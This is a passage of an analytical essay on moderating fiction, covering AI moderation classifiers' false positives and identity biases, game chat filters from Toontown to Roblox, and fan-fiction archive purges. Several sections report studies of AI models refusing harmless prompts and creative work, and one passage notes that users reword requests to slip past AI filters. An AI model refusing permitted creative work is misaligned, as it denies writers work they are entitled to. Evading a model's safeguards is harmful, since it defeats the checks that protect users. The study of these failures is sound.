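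The rate could be close to zero under a third rule, OpenAI's own, because OpenAI's "violence" category covers text that merely depicts death or injury, such as a *Daredevil* fight.

The TV-14 result surprised the researchers because OpenAI allows users as young as 13. But TV-14 marks a show as unsuitable for children under 14, so 13-year-olds are a year too young for it. The TV-PG result is harder to defend, since that label warns only about younger children.

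Developers also run into mismatches between test labels and their own policies when they compare classifiers. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a classifier for conversations between users and AI assistants. It performed best among specialised classifiers on public tests after its developers removed the items whose labels disagreed with their policy. This is a fair way to test whether a classifier follows its policy, but it doesn't show whether the policy suits fiction.

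Labels made for companion chatbots suit fiction especially badly. *CompanionSafe* (2026) uses 13 categories of harm, including manipulation, control and infidelity. A companion that manipulates a lonely user is harmful, but manipulation and infidelity may be the whole plot of a melodrama. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests language models as judges of companion chats. The judge must call each conversation "Safe" or "Unsafe", although it also fills in a scale with a midpoint for cases that are "Difficult to tell". One of the benchmark's categories is verbal aggression, so a "School Bully" character who does what the user asked for could easily count as a failure.

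### Whose stories the filters flag

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) asked whether filters make more mistakes on text about some groups of people than others. The team, which included some of the television researchers, tested five moderation systems on about 544,000 short online texts, such as comments and tweets, and 23,722 longer ones. The longer texts were plots of films and television episodes, plus test texts that OpenAI had published.

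The researchers used age ratings to label the plots, so nobody had to read them. A plot counted as permitted if the film was rated PG-13 or below, or the episode TV-14 or below. These labels work for finding false positives, but the researchers warn against using them to find misses, since the plot of an R-rated film may contain nothing objectionable.

The researchers marked each text as relating to any of nine groups. Most of the short texts already had group labels assigned by people, and the phrases in one set named the group outright. For the other short texts and OpenAI's test texts, they searched for words that refer to a group, and for films they mostly used Wikipedia's categories. They then divided the false-positive rate for each group by the rate for all permitted texts. A value of 2 means that the filter wrongly flags text about that group twice as often as it flags permitted texts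 overall.

The table gives the overall rates on the longer texts and the worst-treated group for the three systems that return a yes-or-no flag. The Anthropic entry is a Claude model running a sample moderation prompt that Anthropic published for developers, not the classifiers that guard Claude itself.

| Filter | False-positive rate | Worst ratio, all longer texts | Worst ratio, film plots only |
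|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3% | 5.05 (men) | 1.64 (non-Christian religions, 8 wrong flags) |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 2.35 (non-Christian religions) | 10.5 (non-Christian religions, 1 wrong flag) |
| Anthropic's prompt | 8% | 2.96 (men) | 2.06 (non-Christian religions, 10 wrong flags) |

Anthropic's prompt wrongly flagged about 25% of the permitted texts about men, but this is probably not a result about fiction. Of the 784 longer texts about men, 384 came from OpenAI's test texts, compared with 400 of the 3,114 about women. OpenAI collected those texts to test a moderation system, so they are likely to be harder to judge than film synopses, which would raise the overall error rate for a group with a higher proportion of them. In film plots alone, men are not the worst-treated group for any of the three filters.

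Some of the ratios are meaningless because the counts are so small. Llama Guard's ratio of 10.5 is based on one plot, and the largest ratio in the study, 78 for Christian text in short television summaries, is based on a single wrong flag.

The finding about non-Christian religions is better supported. All five systems treated text about these religions worse than other text, even after the researchers controlled for its length and the type of collection it came from. But the film data groups films about Satanism and Voodoo with films about Judaism, Islam and Buddhism. Many of the Satanism and Voodoo films are presumably horror films, which filters might flag whatever religion they involve. This problem doesn't affect the online comments, where OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged text about non-Christian religions 2.19 times as often as usual.

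The researchers tested whether the words themselves cause errors, using an existing set of short phrases that differ only in the group they name, such as "hug" followed by an identity term. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged phrases about LGBT people at 3.59 times the average rate and phrases about straight people at 1.83 times. It made almost no mistakes on the other seven groups, probably because OpenAI had trained it on similar phrases. A love story that calls its characters gay may score higher on the filter than the same story without the word.

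The flags often followed stereotypes. The filters tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about sexual orientation, whether straight or not, as sexual. The researchers also read 50 longer texts that each system had wrongly flagged. Violence appeared in 29 of the texts flagged by OpenAI's system and 32 of those flagged using Anthropic's prompt. In 34 of Llama Guard's 50, they found none of the themes they were looking for, and many seemed entirely harmless.

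Language models that read the text can be just as uneven. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, and on average they refused 44% of requests. Explicit language and African American English, especially one racial slur, almost always led to a refusal. Some refusals cited a rule against content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the survivors were describing their own injuries. The interviews were not fiction, but a novelist writing convincing dialogue for the same people would use the same words.

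### What these rates mean for a 50-turn story

Proebsting and colleagues' overall rates allow a rough estimate of how often a fiction service would block harmless turns. At a false-positive rate of 3%, a harmless story of 50 turns would have an average of 1.5 turns blocked by mistake. This assumes that the service checks each turn once, permits whatever a PG-13 film could contain, and blocks every turn it flags, and that a turn is as hard to judge as one of the longer texts in the study.

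The way errors are distributed changes the share of stories affected, but not the average number of errors per story. If errors occur independently across turns, 78% of stories contain at least one. If the story instead has five scenes of ten turns, and the filter wrongly flags either all of a scene or none of it, only 14% of stories contain a mistaken block, but those stories lose more than ten turns on average.

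| Filter | Mean mistaken blocks | Stories affected, independent errors | Stories affected, whole scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3% | 1.5 | 78% | 14% |
| Llama Guard, 6% | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| Anthropic's prompt, 8% | 4 | 98% | 34% |

Real stories probably fall between the last two columns, since false alarms tend to cluster.

The assumption that a turn is as hard to classify as a synopsis could be wrong in either direction. Turns should score higher because they describe the knife going in, where a synopsis only reports that a guard was stabbed. But turns are also shorter, and most of the systems made more mistakes on longer texts. A service loses the advantage of shorter text if it rechecks the recent story along with each new turn.

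What gets flagged also depends on the deployer's threshold. Between the two audits, OpenAI's apparent threshold for violence fell from about 0.62 to 0.58, and the one for sexual content involving minors rose from about 0.24 to 0.32. The researchers inferred these from the highest score that was not flagged and the lowest that was. Scores from different versions may not be comparable, but a deployer that relied on OpenAI's flags could have had the same scene allowed one month and flagged the next.

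### What newer models refuse

In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, a 2024 study of comedians who tried writing with language models, one participant reported that the model refused to write dark material because it "sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". Refusals that crude have become rarer on standard tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested current models on several collections of harmless prompts that look risky. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older collection, and between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. New models therefore still refuse some harmless prompts, but none of these prompts tests long fiction, so the figures don't measure how often the models would refuse a harmless story.

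The same study separated refusals by source. On one collection, Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the harmless prompts. Anthropic's classifier stopped 17.4% before the model could finish an answer, and the model itself declined 6.2%. A deployer can tell the model in its system prompt that it is writing a war novel, which may prevent some of the model's own refusals but may do nothing about a classifier that the provider runs.

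Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries, and the other half, matched by genre and period, had not. The models refused in only 30 of 40,800 answers, or 0.07%. Instead, they added warnings, and did so 8 to 15 percentage points more often for the books that had drawn complaints.

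The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which is unreliable. In the Door-in-the-Face study, that method put Opus 5's refusal rate at 7.0% of prompts, while a closer reading put it at 11.5%. It also overstated GPT-5 mini's refusals. Even if the researchers' search missed half of the refusals, the true rate would still be tiny.

Allowing a model to discuss a book is much easier than allowing it to write one, because the model can tell a librarian why parents objected to a novel without producing any of the scene they objected to. The near absence of refusals therefore doesn't contradict *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026), which lists "overzealous safety filters" among the weaknesses of current models for interactive stories. Its tasks cover what a designer of such stories needs, including dialogue trees, backstories, conflicts and complete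 small games.

*Beyond Compliance* (2026) showed 22 creative writers deliberately written refusals of harmless requests. Whether a refusal prompted useful reflection depended on the stage of the work, the writer's beliefs about good writing and the role the writer gave the AI. The writers knew they were in a study, though, and someone whose story stops mid-scene has less reason to reflect.

### Filters that read the whole conversation

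Some classifiers score a message together with the surrounding text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested this on requests about lawyers' professional rules, scoring each request alone and then with the model's reply. With the reply included, Amazon's Bedrock filter caught more violations in all three sets of rules. Its false-positive rate fell from 10.8% to 4.3% in one set and from 5.4% to 0.9% in another, but rose from 2% to 4% in the third. The second test left out requests that the model had refused, so the comparison isn't exact.

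Longer conversations are harder to filter. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors that accumulate evidence of risk from turn to turn, using about 1,000 harmless conversations between users and chatbots with 2 to 16 user turns each. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% of the conversations at one setting and 20% at another. By comparison, a filter that errs on 3% of turns would interrupt 39% of 16-turn conversations if its errors were independent. But the test excluded conversations containing known unsafe keywords, which would be common in adventure stories.

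A second detector in the study flagged none of the harmless conversations, but only after the researchers reset its threshold. With their original threshold, set on a different collection of conversations, it flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample. A fiction service that bought such a detector would need to set the threshold on stories like those its users write, and someone would have to read and label those stories first.

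## Online games: word filters, permitted phrases and evasion

Online game makers were filtering players' text long before anyone wrote stories with a language model. They have tried lists of forbidden words, lists of permitted words, menus of prewritten sentences and human review, and some now use language models as filters. Players have found ways around most of these. Unlike in private AI fiction, the text goes to another person, often a child.

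### Permitted words and permitted sentences

In 1996 Disney was considering HercWorld, an online world for children based on its film *Hercules*. F. Randall Farmer, whose company advised Disney, tells the story in *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (Habitat Chronicles, 2007). Disney's standard was that no child would be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed". Farmer and his partners replied that the game could not meet this standard and have chat unless Disney paid for extremely expensive moderation.

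While Disney was planning HercWorld, someone from the company suggested letting children chat by building sentences out of a small vocabulary of safe words. HercWorld's manager had already tried that at Knowledge Adventure, a maker of children's software, for an online project linking sick children in hospitals. The team there had spent several weeks on menus that offered only the basic parts of grammar and harmless nouns such as cars and animals. The first 14-year-old boy to try them produced an obscene sentence about a giraffe and a rabbit within minutes, and Knowledge Adventure abandoned the approach. Disney dropped chat from its plans and never built HercWorld.

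An allowlist of words fails like this because the developer approves words one at a time, while the meaning comes from the combination. A list of 850 words allows

$$850^6 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{17}$$

different strings of six words. Even if only one in a billion makes sense, about 380 million sentences remain, far too many for anyone to read in advance. Deleting "giraffe" wouldn't have helped much either, because almost any noun can stand in for a body part and the listener will work out the rest.

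An allowlist of sentences lets the developer review every complete message in advance, before a child can send it. Disney first used one on a small chat site for Zoog Disney, its television programming for pre-teens, where players picked from dozens of finished sentences. The site ran for about six months. In 2002 Disney used the idea again as SpeedChat in Toontown, its online game for children. Players chose a subject and then a sentence, and the game filled in details, such as completing "I need to find" with whatever the player's current task required.

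Permitted phrases limit what a message can mean to a stranger, but they can't stop two players from agreeing on their own signals. Toontown let friends type freely to each other, with a parent's permission, once they had exchanged a secret code. Disney expected children to share these codes in person on the playground, and SpeedChat had no phrase for passing one on. But players could visit each other's houses, and hosts began arranging their furniture into the characters of the code while the visitor wrote them down and replied "Okay". Farmer had warned Disney in 1996 that players would be able to chat in any world with movable objects.

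Toontown Rewritten, a fan-run successor, lets players type only words from an approved dictionary. It also has a blocklist, according to the Toontown Rewritten Wiki's *SpeedChat Plus*, presumably because players can combine approved words into forbidden messages.

### Habbo: silence, then 850 words

In June 2012 Channel 4 News, a British television programme, reported that young users of Habbo Hotel, a social game in which people meet and chat in virtual rooms, were receiving sexual messages and requests for sexual contact. Habbo's Finnish owner, Sulake, told the programme that it employed more than 225 moderators, who tracked some 70 million lines of conversation a day. Even if every moderator worked every day, that is about 311,000 lines each, or nearly 11 a second over an eight-hour shift. The moderators could only have read lines flagged by a filter or a complaint.

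One investor, Balderton Capital, pulled out, and on 12 June Habbo muted its entire site, The Next Web reported. This blocked harmless messages as well as sexual ones. Sulake's chief executive, Paul LaFontaine, then promised to restore chat in phases, market by market, starting with live tests in Finland (GamesIndustry.biz's *Sulake*).

*The Beginning of the Great Unmute!*, on the fan site Habbox, described the Finnish version. Users had to pass a safety quiz before they could type about 850 approved words, in Finnish and English. Padlocks replaced everything else, which Habbox found made conversation "nigh impossible". Visitors to one room could propose words for the list. A new button took a user straight out of a room and opened a call for help.

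A vocabulary of 850 words was too small for ordinary conversation, though Knowledge Adventure's trial suggests that it was large enough to write an obscene sentence. LaFontaine said the tests would check that the new system made the site safer, but he didn't say how Sulake would measure that.

According to The Next Web, chat returned in Spain and Brazil in the same week as in Finland, and later in the Netherlands, France, Germany and Italy. Habbo later went back to using a list of forbidden words instead of a list of permitted ones. Sulake's *Habbo DSA Qualitative Report* describes a filter that replaces offensive words with "bobba", along with human moderators, graded penalties and a right of appeal.

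### Lego Universe: obscene shapes and trusted friends

The studio NetDevil opened Lego Universe, an online game for the LEGO Group, in October 2010. Players built models from virtual bricks, so NetDevil had to deal with obscene shapes as well as obscene words. The game developer Megan Fox recalled in 2015 that her team had tried to write software to detect the shapes and found it "utterly impossible at any scale" (MCV's *Megan Fox reflects on Lego Universe’s “dong detection” software*). Some players hid the shapes from the program, and others built them from parts that only a person would recognise as one shape. Each brick was harmless on its own, like the word "giraffe", so checking the parts worked no better than it had with sentences.

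NetDevil sent screenshots of every model to human moderators instead, and other players couldn't see a model until a moderator had approved it. Fox remembers the moderators becoming the game's largest running cost. NetDevil also tried to get dangerous exchanges to moderators first, according to GeekDad's *Lego Universe* (2010).

The wait was a problem for the game's intended players. Ryan Seabury, the creative director, told Game Developer that an eight-year-old who has built a dinosaur wants to show it to a friend immediately. So NetDevil created a second set of rules for "best friends", whose families had verified who they were. Best friends could see each other's unchecked models and chat more freely. Seabury compared this to children playing in a basement, where parents don't monitor every word.

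Few players seem to have signed up. GamesRadar's *Lego Universe review* complained that the process asked for details as personal as a passport number and that most players avoided it. The private arrangement could have saved the moderators a lot of work, but only if players used it.

In a 2021 podcast, LEGO lists the unexpectedly high cost of child safety in an open-ended building game among the reasons it closed Lego Universe in January 2012. Other reasons included weak marketing, the need for a powerful computer, and the company's impatience with a $125 million investment. Human checks were hard to fund because the game had 2.3 million registered players after it became partly free, but only about 100,000 subscribers, who brought in at most $1 million a month. Players who paid nothing could still build on one property, and every model they wanted to show to strangers would have needed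 a moderator.

### Innocent words and altered spellings

Blocklists can also block harmless text. This is called the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. In 1996 a filter at the internet provider AOL stopped the town's residents from opening accounts. A filter that forbids "ass" wherever the letters occur will block "class", "passenger" and "assassin", a word that players of a fantasy game are likely to use. AI Dungeon's error over the 8-year-old laptop was similar.

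A developer can avoid these errors by matching whole words only, but then any altered spelling gets through. Catching altered spellings requires a looser match, which blocks more harmless text. Suppose a filter forbids "kill" and anything that differs from it by one letter. Each of the four letters can change to 25 others, which adds 100 strings, including "will", "hill" and "bill". If the filter also ignores spaces to catch words that players have split, it will find "ass" in "Ines was safe".

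Evasion pushes developers to match words more loosely. A player who sees hash marks in place of a word knows that the filter caught that version and can try another. Other players see the versions that work and copy them. The company eventually adds these to its list, players move on to new ones, and the growing list blocks more innocent words. Some players may then alter their spelling just to get ordinary sentences through, which makes an odd spelling weaker evidence of bad intent.

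Players can adapt much faster than the company that runs a game. In Habitat Chronicles' *Gnome Rain* (2007), Farmer describes a filter in the online game *World of Warcraft* meant to stop traders from advertising their websites in public chat. It worked for a few days, until the traders began advertising with falling gnomes instead of text. Farmer considers text filters a symptom of deeper problems in a product's design.

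*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (Georgia Tech, 2016) describes a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues of how Instagram users changed the spelling of restricted hashtags. In 2012 Instagram removed several hashtags used by people who promote eating disorders from its search results and put warnings on others, though people could still post the banned tags. In 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, the researchers found that users had almost stopped using the banned tags but had replaced the 17 restricted tags with hundreds of altered ones, about 40 for each on average and 107 for one of them. Posts under the altered tags drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the originals. Posts under the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts by the wider community of people with eating disorders.

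The ban probably caused the new spellings, because spelling didn't change in this way on Twitter over the same period. The university's headline also claims that banning words makes the problem worse, but these numbers don't establish that. People who learn an altered tag are probably the most committed members, and they might have liked and commented more under any tag. Reducing the number of newcomers who came across the posts was presumably part of the ban's purpose, but the figures don't show whether that happened.

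The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box. Neither measure gives users a reason to change their spelling, because the original spelling still works.

### Roblox: billions of messages a day

Roblox, a platform for user-made games, filters text on a much larger scale. Roblox (2025) counted 6.1 billion chat messages a day from 97.8 million daily users. For years its filter has replaced forbidden text with a row of hash marks.

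By default, Roblox's filter blocks personal information, such as phone numbers and social media handles. Roblox relaxes this only for adults and for users aged 13 to 17 who have verified each other as "Trusted Connections" (Roblox, 2025). By March 2026, chat inside games was available only between trusted connections or between users of similar ages whose ages Roblox had checked, according to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). A month later, the company was testing AI summaries that would let players follow a conversation among people in another age group (Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Tests New AI Chat Summaries to Improve Child Safety Online*, 2026).

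Roblox trains its filters to miss as little as possible and accepts that they will wrongly block more text. At its volume, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block about six million harmless messages a day. The company reports a false-positive rate of 1% for its voice classifier but only relative changes for its text filters. A new version of its filter for personal information produced 30% fewer false positives and detected 25% more cases. Moving the threshold alone would improve one of these only by worsening the other, so the classifier itself must have improved.

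In the March 2026 update, small specialised models still handle most messages, but they pass uncertain ones to very large models that can consider more context. Roblox reports that this cut missed cases of personal information by a factor of 20. It gives no starting rate, so the fall could be from 20% to 1% or from 2% to 0.1%.

The same update began to rewrite profanity instead of hiding it. "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!", with a notice to everyone in the chat, and the sender still faces the usual penalties. Roblox had already found that warnings and short time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5%. Penalties from abuse reports also fell, by 6%. Because those reports come from people rather than from the filter, some of the improvement was probably real and not just the result of players getting better at evasion.

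In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) checked what the filter leaves visible. They recorded video of the public chat in four popular games in 2024 and 2025, before the rewriting began, and converted it into about two million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked some of the text in more than 4% of the messages. The share was 3.0% in Adopt Me! and 6.3% in Berry Avenue RP, a role-play game.

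Roblox reports that as little as 0.01% of the content uploaded in most of 2024 broke its rules, which is over 400 times lower. That count also covers voice and images, and Roblox may not treat every masked word as a violation. If it does, either players in these four games break the rules unusually often or much of the masking is mistaken. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they saw the text only after the filter had hidden the words.

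The researchers could still look for misses. They divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and had a language model label each block. On 2,000 blocks that people had also labelled, the model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of its flags were right. To keep the work manageable, the researchers then read a sample of 440 blocks from those the model had flagged as unsafe with the most confidence, and judged 322 (73%) to be unsafe. The model's accuracy varied widely by subject.

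| Subject of the flag | Blocks read | Really unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the conversation to another app | 40 | 93% |
| Bullying and harassment | 60 | 85% |
| Threats and violence | 60 | 82% |
| Grooming | 80 | 68% |
| Sexual content | 80 | 49% |

Even with 50 messages of context, the model was wrong about half the time on sexual content, the category that matters most to many fiction services.

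The unsafe conversations included attempts to learn where a child lived, arrange a meeting or obtain intimate pictures. Many consisted of messages that would look harmless on their own, such as a question about age followed by one about other apps. The filter was much better at catching single explicit words, but readers could often work out the hidden words from the surrounding messages.

Kaushik and Hasan studied evasion by reading 12,612 messages from 94 users whose text Roblox had masked before. These users changed their wording after a block and refined it over time, and some sent test messages to find out what would pass. Because the researchers chose users the filter had already acted on, the results don't show how common evasion is among ordinary players.

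### Text that nobody else receives

All these games restricted text because of who might read it, and they relaxed the rules between players who knew each other. Toontown did this with secret codes, Lego Universe with best friends and Roblox with trusted connections. In a private AI story, the user is the only reader, so there are no strangers to protect, and the closest equivalent question is how old the user is. The exception is when the model itself behaves like a dangerous stranger, as some Character.AI characters did with children.

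Word lists work no better for fiction than for games, as AI Dungeon's old safe mode showed. The only list that controlled meaning in these games was a menu of finished sentences, which would prevent fiction writers from writing their own.

Mistaken blocks also do more harm in fiction. A Roblox player who sees hash marks has lost one remark while the game continues, but on a fiction service the text is the whole experience. Rewriting the text, as Roblox does, might not be much better, since making a villain's threats polite changes the character, and the writer may have chosen each word with care.

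People evade AI filters much as they evade games' filters, by rewording their requests until the filter no longer recognises them. But a fiction service can also check the model's reply, which the user did not write. It also has more time to do so, because its users already wait for the model to write a paragraph, whereas Roblox has to filter a message within milliseconds to keep a conversation moving. Users would be less likely to notice a slower, more careful second check on uncertain passages, though the service would have to pay for it.

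Roblox now lets developers generate text with language models inside their games, including for characters that players can talk to. In July 2025 it released a safety model for such text, Roblox Guard 1.0 (Roblox, 2025). If one of these characters speaks in a shared room, its reply to one player may reach several others of different ages, so the developer can't set the content limit by the age of the player who asked.

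## Fan-fiction archives and forums: purges and migration

Players who dislike a game's word filter mostly respell their words and keep playing, but fan-fiction writers have more often left the sites that restricted them. Since 2002, several sites that host fan fiction have deleted or restricted sexual material, and each time some users went elsewhere. These departures are better documented than those from AI services because the users argued in public and researchers later asked them what had happened.

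The main account is Fiesler and Dym's *Moving Across Lands* (2020). They interviewed 28 users of one archive and then, in early 2018, surveyed 1,886 people who had spent at least ten years in fandom, the community that makes and discusses stories and art about existing characters. Respondents listed the sites they had used, when they used them, and why they joined and left. The researchers found most respondents through Tumblr and reached few people who had given up on fandom altogether, so the survey probably understates the damage the moves did.

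### FanFiction.Net: deletion without warning

FanFiction.Net, the oldest of the large fan-fiction archives, deleted its explicit stories in September 2002. One survey respondent remembered the site going offline for the first anniversary of the 11 September attacks and coming back without those stories. Other respondents said the policy was hard to find and interpret, and that the site seemed to enforce it at random. In June 2012 the site deleted another large batch of stories under the same rule.

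The site has an M rating for mature stories but forbids anything more explicit. Authors have to guess where M ends, and those who guess wrong can lose the whole story, along with its readers' comments. FIRE, a US free-speech group, says the site has also banned entire forms of writing, including scripts and stories built around song lyrics. Such limits are older than the web. In 1981 Lucasfilm told publishers of *Star Wars* fan magazines that they could continue as long as they printed no pornographic stories.

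FanFiction.Net still held more than six million stories in 2020, despite the deletions. Fiesler and Dym suggest that many dissatisfied writers stayed because they had nowhere better to go until Archive of Our Own opened, seven years after the first purge.

### LiveJournal: a search through people's interests

LiveJournal hosted personal and group blogs, and in the mid-2000s much of fandom posted and discussed its stories there. In late May 2007 the company suspended about 500 journals after an outside campaign group complained about material that sexualised children. To choose which ones to suspend, LiveJournal relied heavily on the interests users had listed in their profiles.

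LiveJournal suspended fan-fiction communities, survivors' support groups and a group that discussed Nabokov's *Lolita* because their profiles listed interests such as "incest" or "rape". Someone who lists these words may approve of the acts, write dark fiction, or be a survivor looking for other survivors. AI filters also treat depiction as endorsement, but on LiveJournal one ambiguous word could remove years of writing by many people. LiveJournal's chief executive apologised within days, and the company restored many of the journals.

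Fans called the episode Strikethrough, because LiveJournal crossed out the names of suspended journals. Eleven years later a survey respondent wrote that the company "never apologized, never even explained their mistakes", although LiveJournal had apologised. More deletions followed when a Russian company bought LiveJournal at the end of 2007, and some respondents blamed the new owner for "cracking down".

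LiveJournal was the only site in the survey where most former users said they had left because of its policies. Yet the number of respondents using it did not noticeably fall until 2010 or 2011, three years after Strikethrough. If LiveJournal had judged its decision by the next year's traffic, it would have wrongly concluded that fans had accepted it.

Fiesler and Dym attribute the delay mainly to a lack of alternatives. Archive of Our Own opened to the public in 2009, and Tumblr, which launched in 2007, took a few years to become popular with fans. LiveJournal use fell as these two grew. Some people also posted to two sites at once, so they may be counted in the survey as LiveJournal users after they had mostly left.

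### Archive of Our Own: labels in place of removal

Archive of Our Own, usually called AO3, was partly a response to LiveJournal. Fans built it and run it through a nonprofit, the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which relies mostly on volunteers. One survey respondent said the appeal was that "the servers would belong to us", so nobody could buy the site and change its rules. AO3 had 347 users when public testing began, and OTW (2026) counted more than 10 million by April 2026. It won a Hugo Award, a major science-fiction prize, in 2019 (Romano, 2019, *The Archive of Our Own just won a Hugo*).

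AO3's *Content Policy* (2026) sets a goal of "maximum inclusiveness of fanwork content" and commits the archive to hosting works that other sites might consider immoral or explicit. Authors label their stories, and readers decide what to open.

An author gives each story a rating, from General Audiences to Explicit, or leaves it unrated. There are also warnings for four subjects: graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape, and sex involving someone under 18. The author must apply the warnings that fit, state that none do, or decline to say. Authors can add any other tags they like, and readers can search for a tag or exclude it. A reader who wants to be sure of avoiding rape scenes therefore has to exclude both the rape warning and the stories whose authors declined to say.

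Labelling leaves the judgement to the author, who already knows what kind of story a passage belongs to, while a filter has to infer this from the passage. The judgement is also easier, because the author only has to decide whether the story contains a certain kind of scene, not whether it glorifies it. Mistakes do less harm too, because if a reader reports a missing warning, the moderators can have the label corrected and the story stays online.

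The system depends on authors using labels in good faith. The Carolinian's *When fanfiction hub AO3 "tagged" out* (2026) describes *Sexy Times with Wangxian*, a story of more than 250 chapters whose author added new tags with every chapter. The list grew so long that it reportedly broke screen readers and crashed browsers. Each update also moved the story back up the listings, so readers who had no interest in it kept scrolling past it. Moderators temporarily banned the author in February 2021, and AO3 later capped tags at 75 per story.

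### Objections to AO3's rule

In 2016 critics asked AO3 to remove several kinds of story. *AO3 Content Discussion (2016)*, a page on Fanlore, a fan wiki run by AO3's parent organization, the OTW, lists legal fiction about underage sex, rape scenes, abusive relationships and racist stories. It also lists abusive comments that tell writers to kill themselves. These comments are a different problem because they attack a real person who will read them, and removing them does not restrict what fiction may depict.

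Racism is the hardest kind of content to label, because almost no authors will call their own stories racist. They will usually admit that a story contains a rape scene, since many readers want the warning and some are looking for the scene. The 2023 End OTW Racism campaign therefore asked for more than a new tag, calling on the OTW to adopt policies on racist harassment and extremely racist content and to hire a diversity consultant. Stanfill (2024), in *The Platformization of Fandom and its Discontents*, uses the campaign to argue that a nonprofit archive can have many of the same design and governance problems as a commercial platform.

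Other critics warn that minors might reach sexual content on AO3, as Keaten (2026) mentions in *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return*. Labels do little to keep minors out, because most stories are open to people without an account and a reader can get past the notice on an adult story with one click.

AO3's defenders point to what happened on sites that removed stories. FIRE reports that Wattpad, a large commercial story site, took down LGBT stories based on the *Warrior Cats* children's books after parents complained. LiveJournal's search for people who sexualised children also caught survivors of abuse. If AO3 removed stories, its volunteers would have to make thousands of such judgements, and would often rule against the people it was founded to protect.

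This is a good argument against banning stories for being immoral. It is weaker against a narrow rule, such as a ban on stories written to harass a particular person, and it doesn't address the objection about children, which is a reason for age checks. Age checks also cause problems for adults, as adults on Character.AI discovered, and the problems would be serious for people who write erotica under a name their families don't know.

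### Tumblr: a ban on pictures

On 3 December 2018 Tumblr, the blogging site where much of fandom had moved after LiveJournal, announced a ban on adult content. Two weeks earlier it had told users about its "zero tolerance policy" on child sexual exploitation, according to Fortune (2018). The ban covered photos, videos and GIFs that showed genitals or "female-presenting nipples", with exceptions for breastfeeding, health and art. Tumblr still allowed written erotica.

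Tumblr's ban had little effect on fan fiction as text, because many fans kept their stories on AO3 and used Tumblr to post art and talk to each other. The ban affected these fans mostly through an image classifier, which flagged many pictures that the rules allowed, including drawings and photographs with no nudity. Artists could appeal mistaken removals, but a Tumblr post gets most of its audience in the first hours, so an appeal could succeed too late to help.

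SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, put visits to Tumblr at 521 million in December 2018 and 370 million in February 2019, a fall of 29%. Because February has three fewer days, average daily visits fell by less, about 21%. Tumblr must have expected to lose the people who came only for pornography, so these figures don't show how many fans left.

Many fans stayed on Tumblr after the ban. Respondents to the 2018 survey already complained bitterly about the site, and one wrote, "I hate [Tumblr] but there's nothing better." The ban gave them more reason to leave, but they still had no better site to go to. Tumblr still had a busy fan community in November 2026, when its users proposed a holiday to celebrate AO3's return from a long outage.

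### Wattpad: how much plot is enough

Wattpad admits users from the age of 13 and, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, relied on them to state their own age. The company reported finding "stories" that worked as sexual chatrooms, and others connected with grooming. It said it had removed hundreds and was removing thousands more. Unlike private fiction, these pages let strangers contact each other, and some of the users were children.

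In August 2026 Wattpad reworded its rules on sexual content. Parrish (2026) explains in *Readers Are Freaking Out Thinking Wattpad’s Updated Explicit Content Policy* that explicit scenes remain acceptable if the characters are adults and the sex supports the story without being its main purpose. Coercion must not be "glorified". Wattpad said its position had not changed, but many users read the new text as a ban on erotica.

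The new wording seems to exclude a common kind of fan fiction, a single sex scene between two characters the reader already knows. Parrish also asks whether romances with mafia bosses or domineering employers would count as glorified coercion. Keisha D (2026) argues in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal* that nobody can measure a story's main purpose, and that writers will cut intimate scenes in advance to be safe. She expects queer stories to suffer first. She writes for the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, which campaigns against restrictions on fiction.

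The rule is particularly hard to apply with software. Wattpad has introduced tools that find violations faster and on a larger scale than before, and a classifier can estimate how explicit a passage is. But judging whether the passage supports the story requires the other chapters, some of which the author may not have written yet. According to Wattpad's *Transparency Report*, human moderators can remove a reported story, but they may also leave it alone or mark it as mature.

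Users began moving to AO3 within days. *The Rec Center #555* (Gav, 2026), a fan-fiction newsletter, called the move "a tale as old as time". Some established AO3 users worried that newcomers would try to get explicit stories removed by reporting them. *Archive Of Our Own Isn't Worried About The Wattpad User Exodus* (Parrish, 2026) reported AO3's reply that it had no plans to change its rules and doesn't decide cases by the number of reports. Disregarding the number of reports protects unpopular authors, since one person with many followers could prompt a thousand reports against a story they dislike.

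Nobody has published the number of people who moved, and AO3 was already growing fast. OTW counted nine million accounts in August 2025 and 11 million in June 2026 (OTW, 2026), or about 200,000 new accounts a month before Wattpad changed anything. AO3's users posted nearly 2.6 million works in 2025. At that rate they would have added about 1.4 million between early April 2026, when AO3 had over 17 million, and late October, when it had about 18 million. The totals are rounded, but the increase looks like ordinary growth. Many of the people who moved may have been readers, who don't add to the count of works, or writers who posted in both places.

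### What gets a community to move

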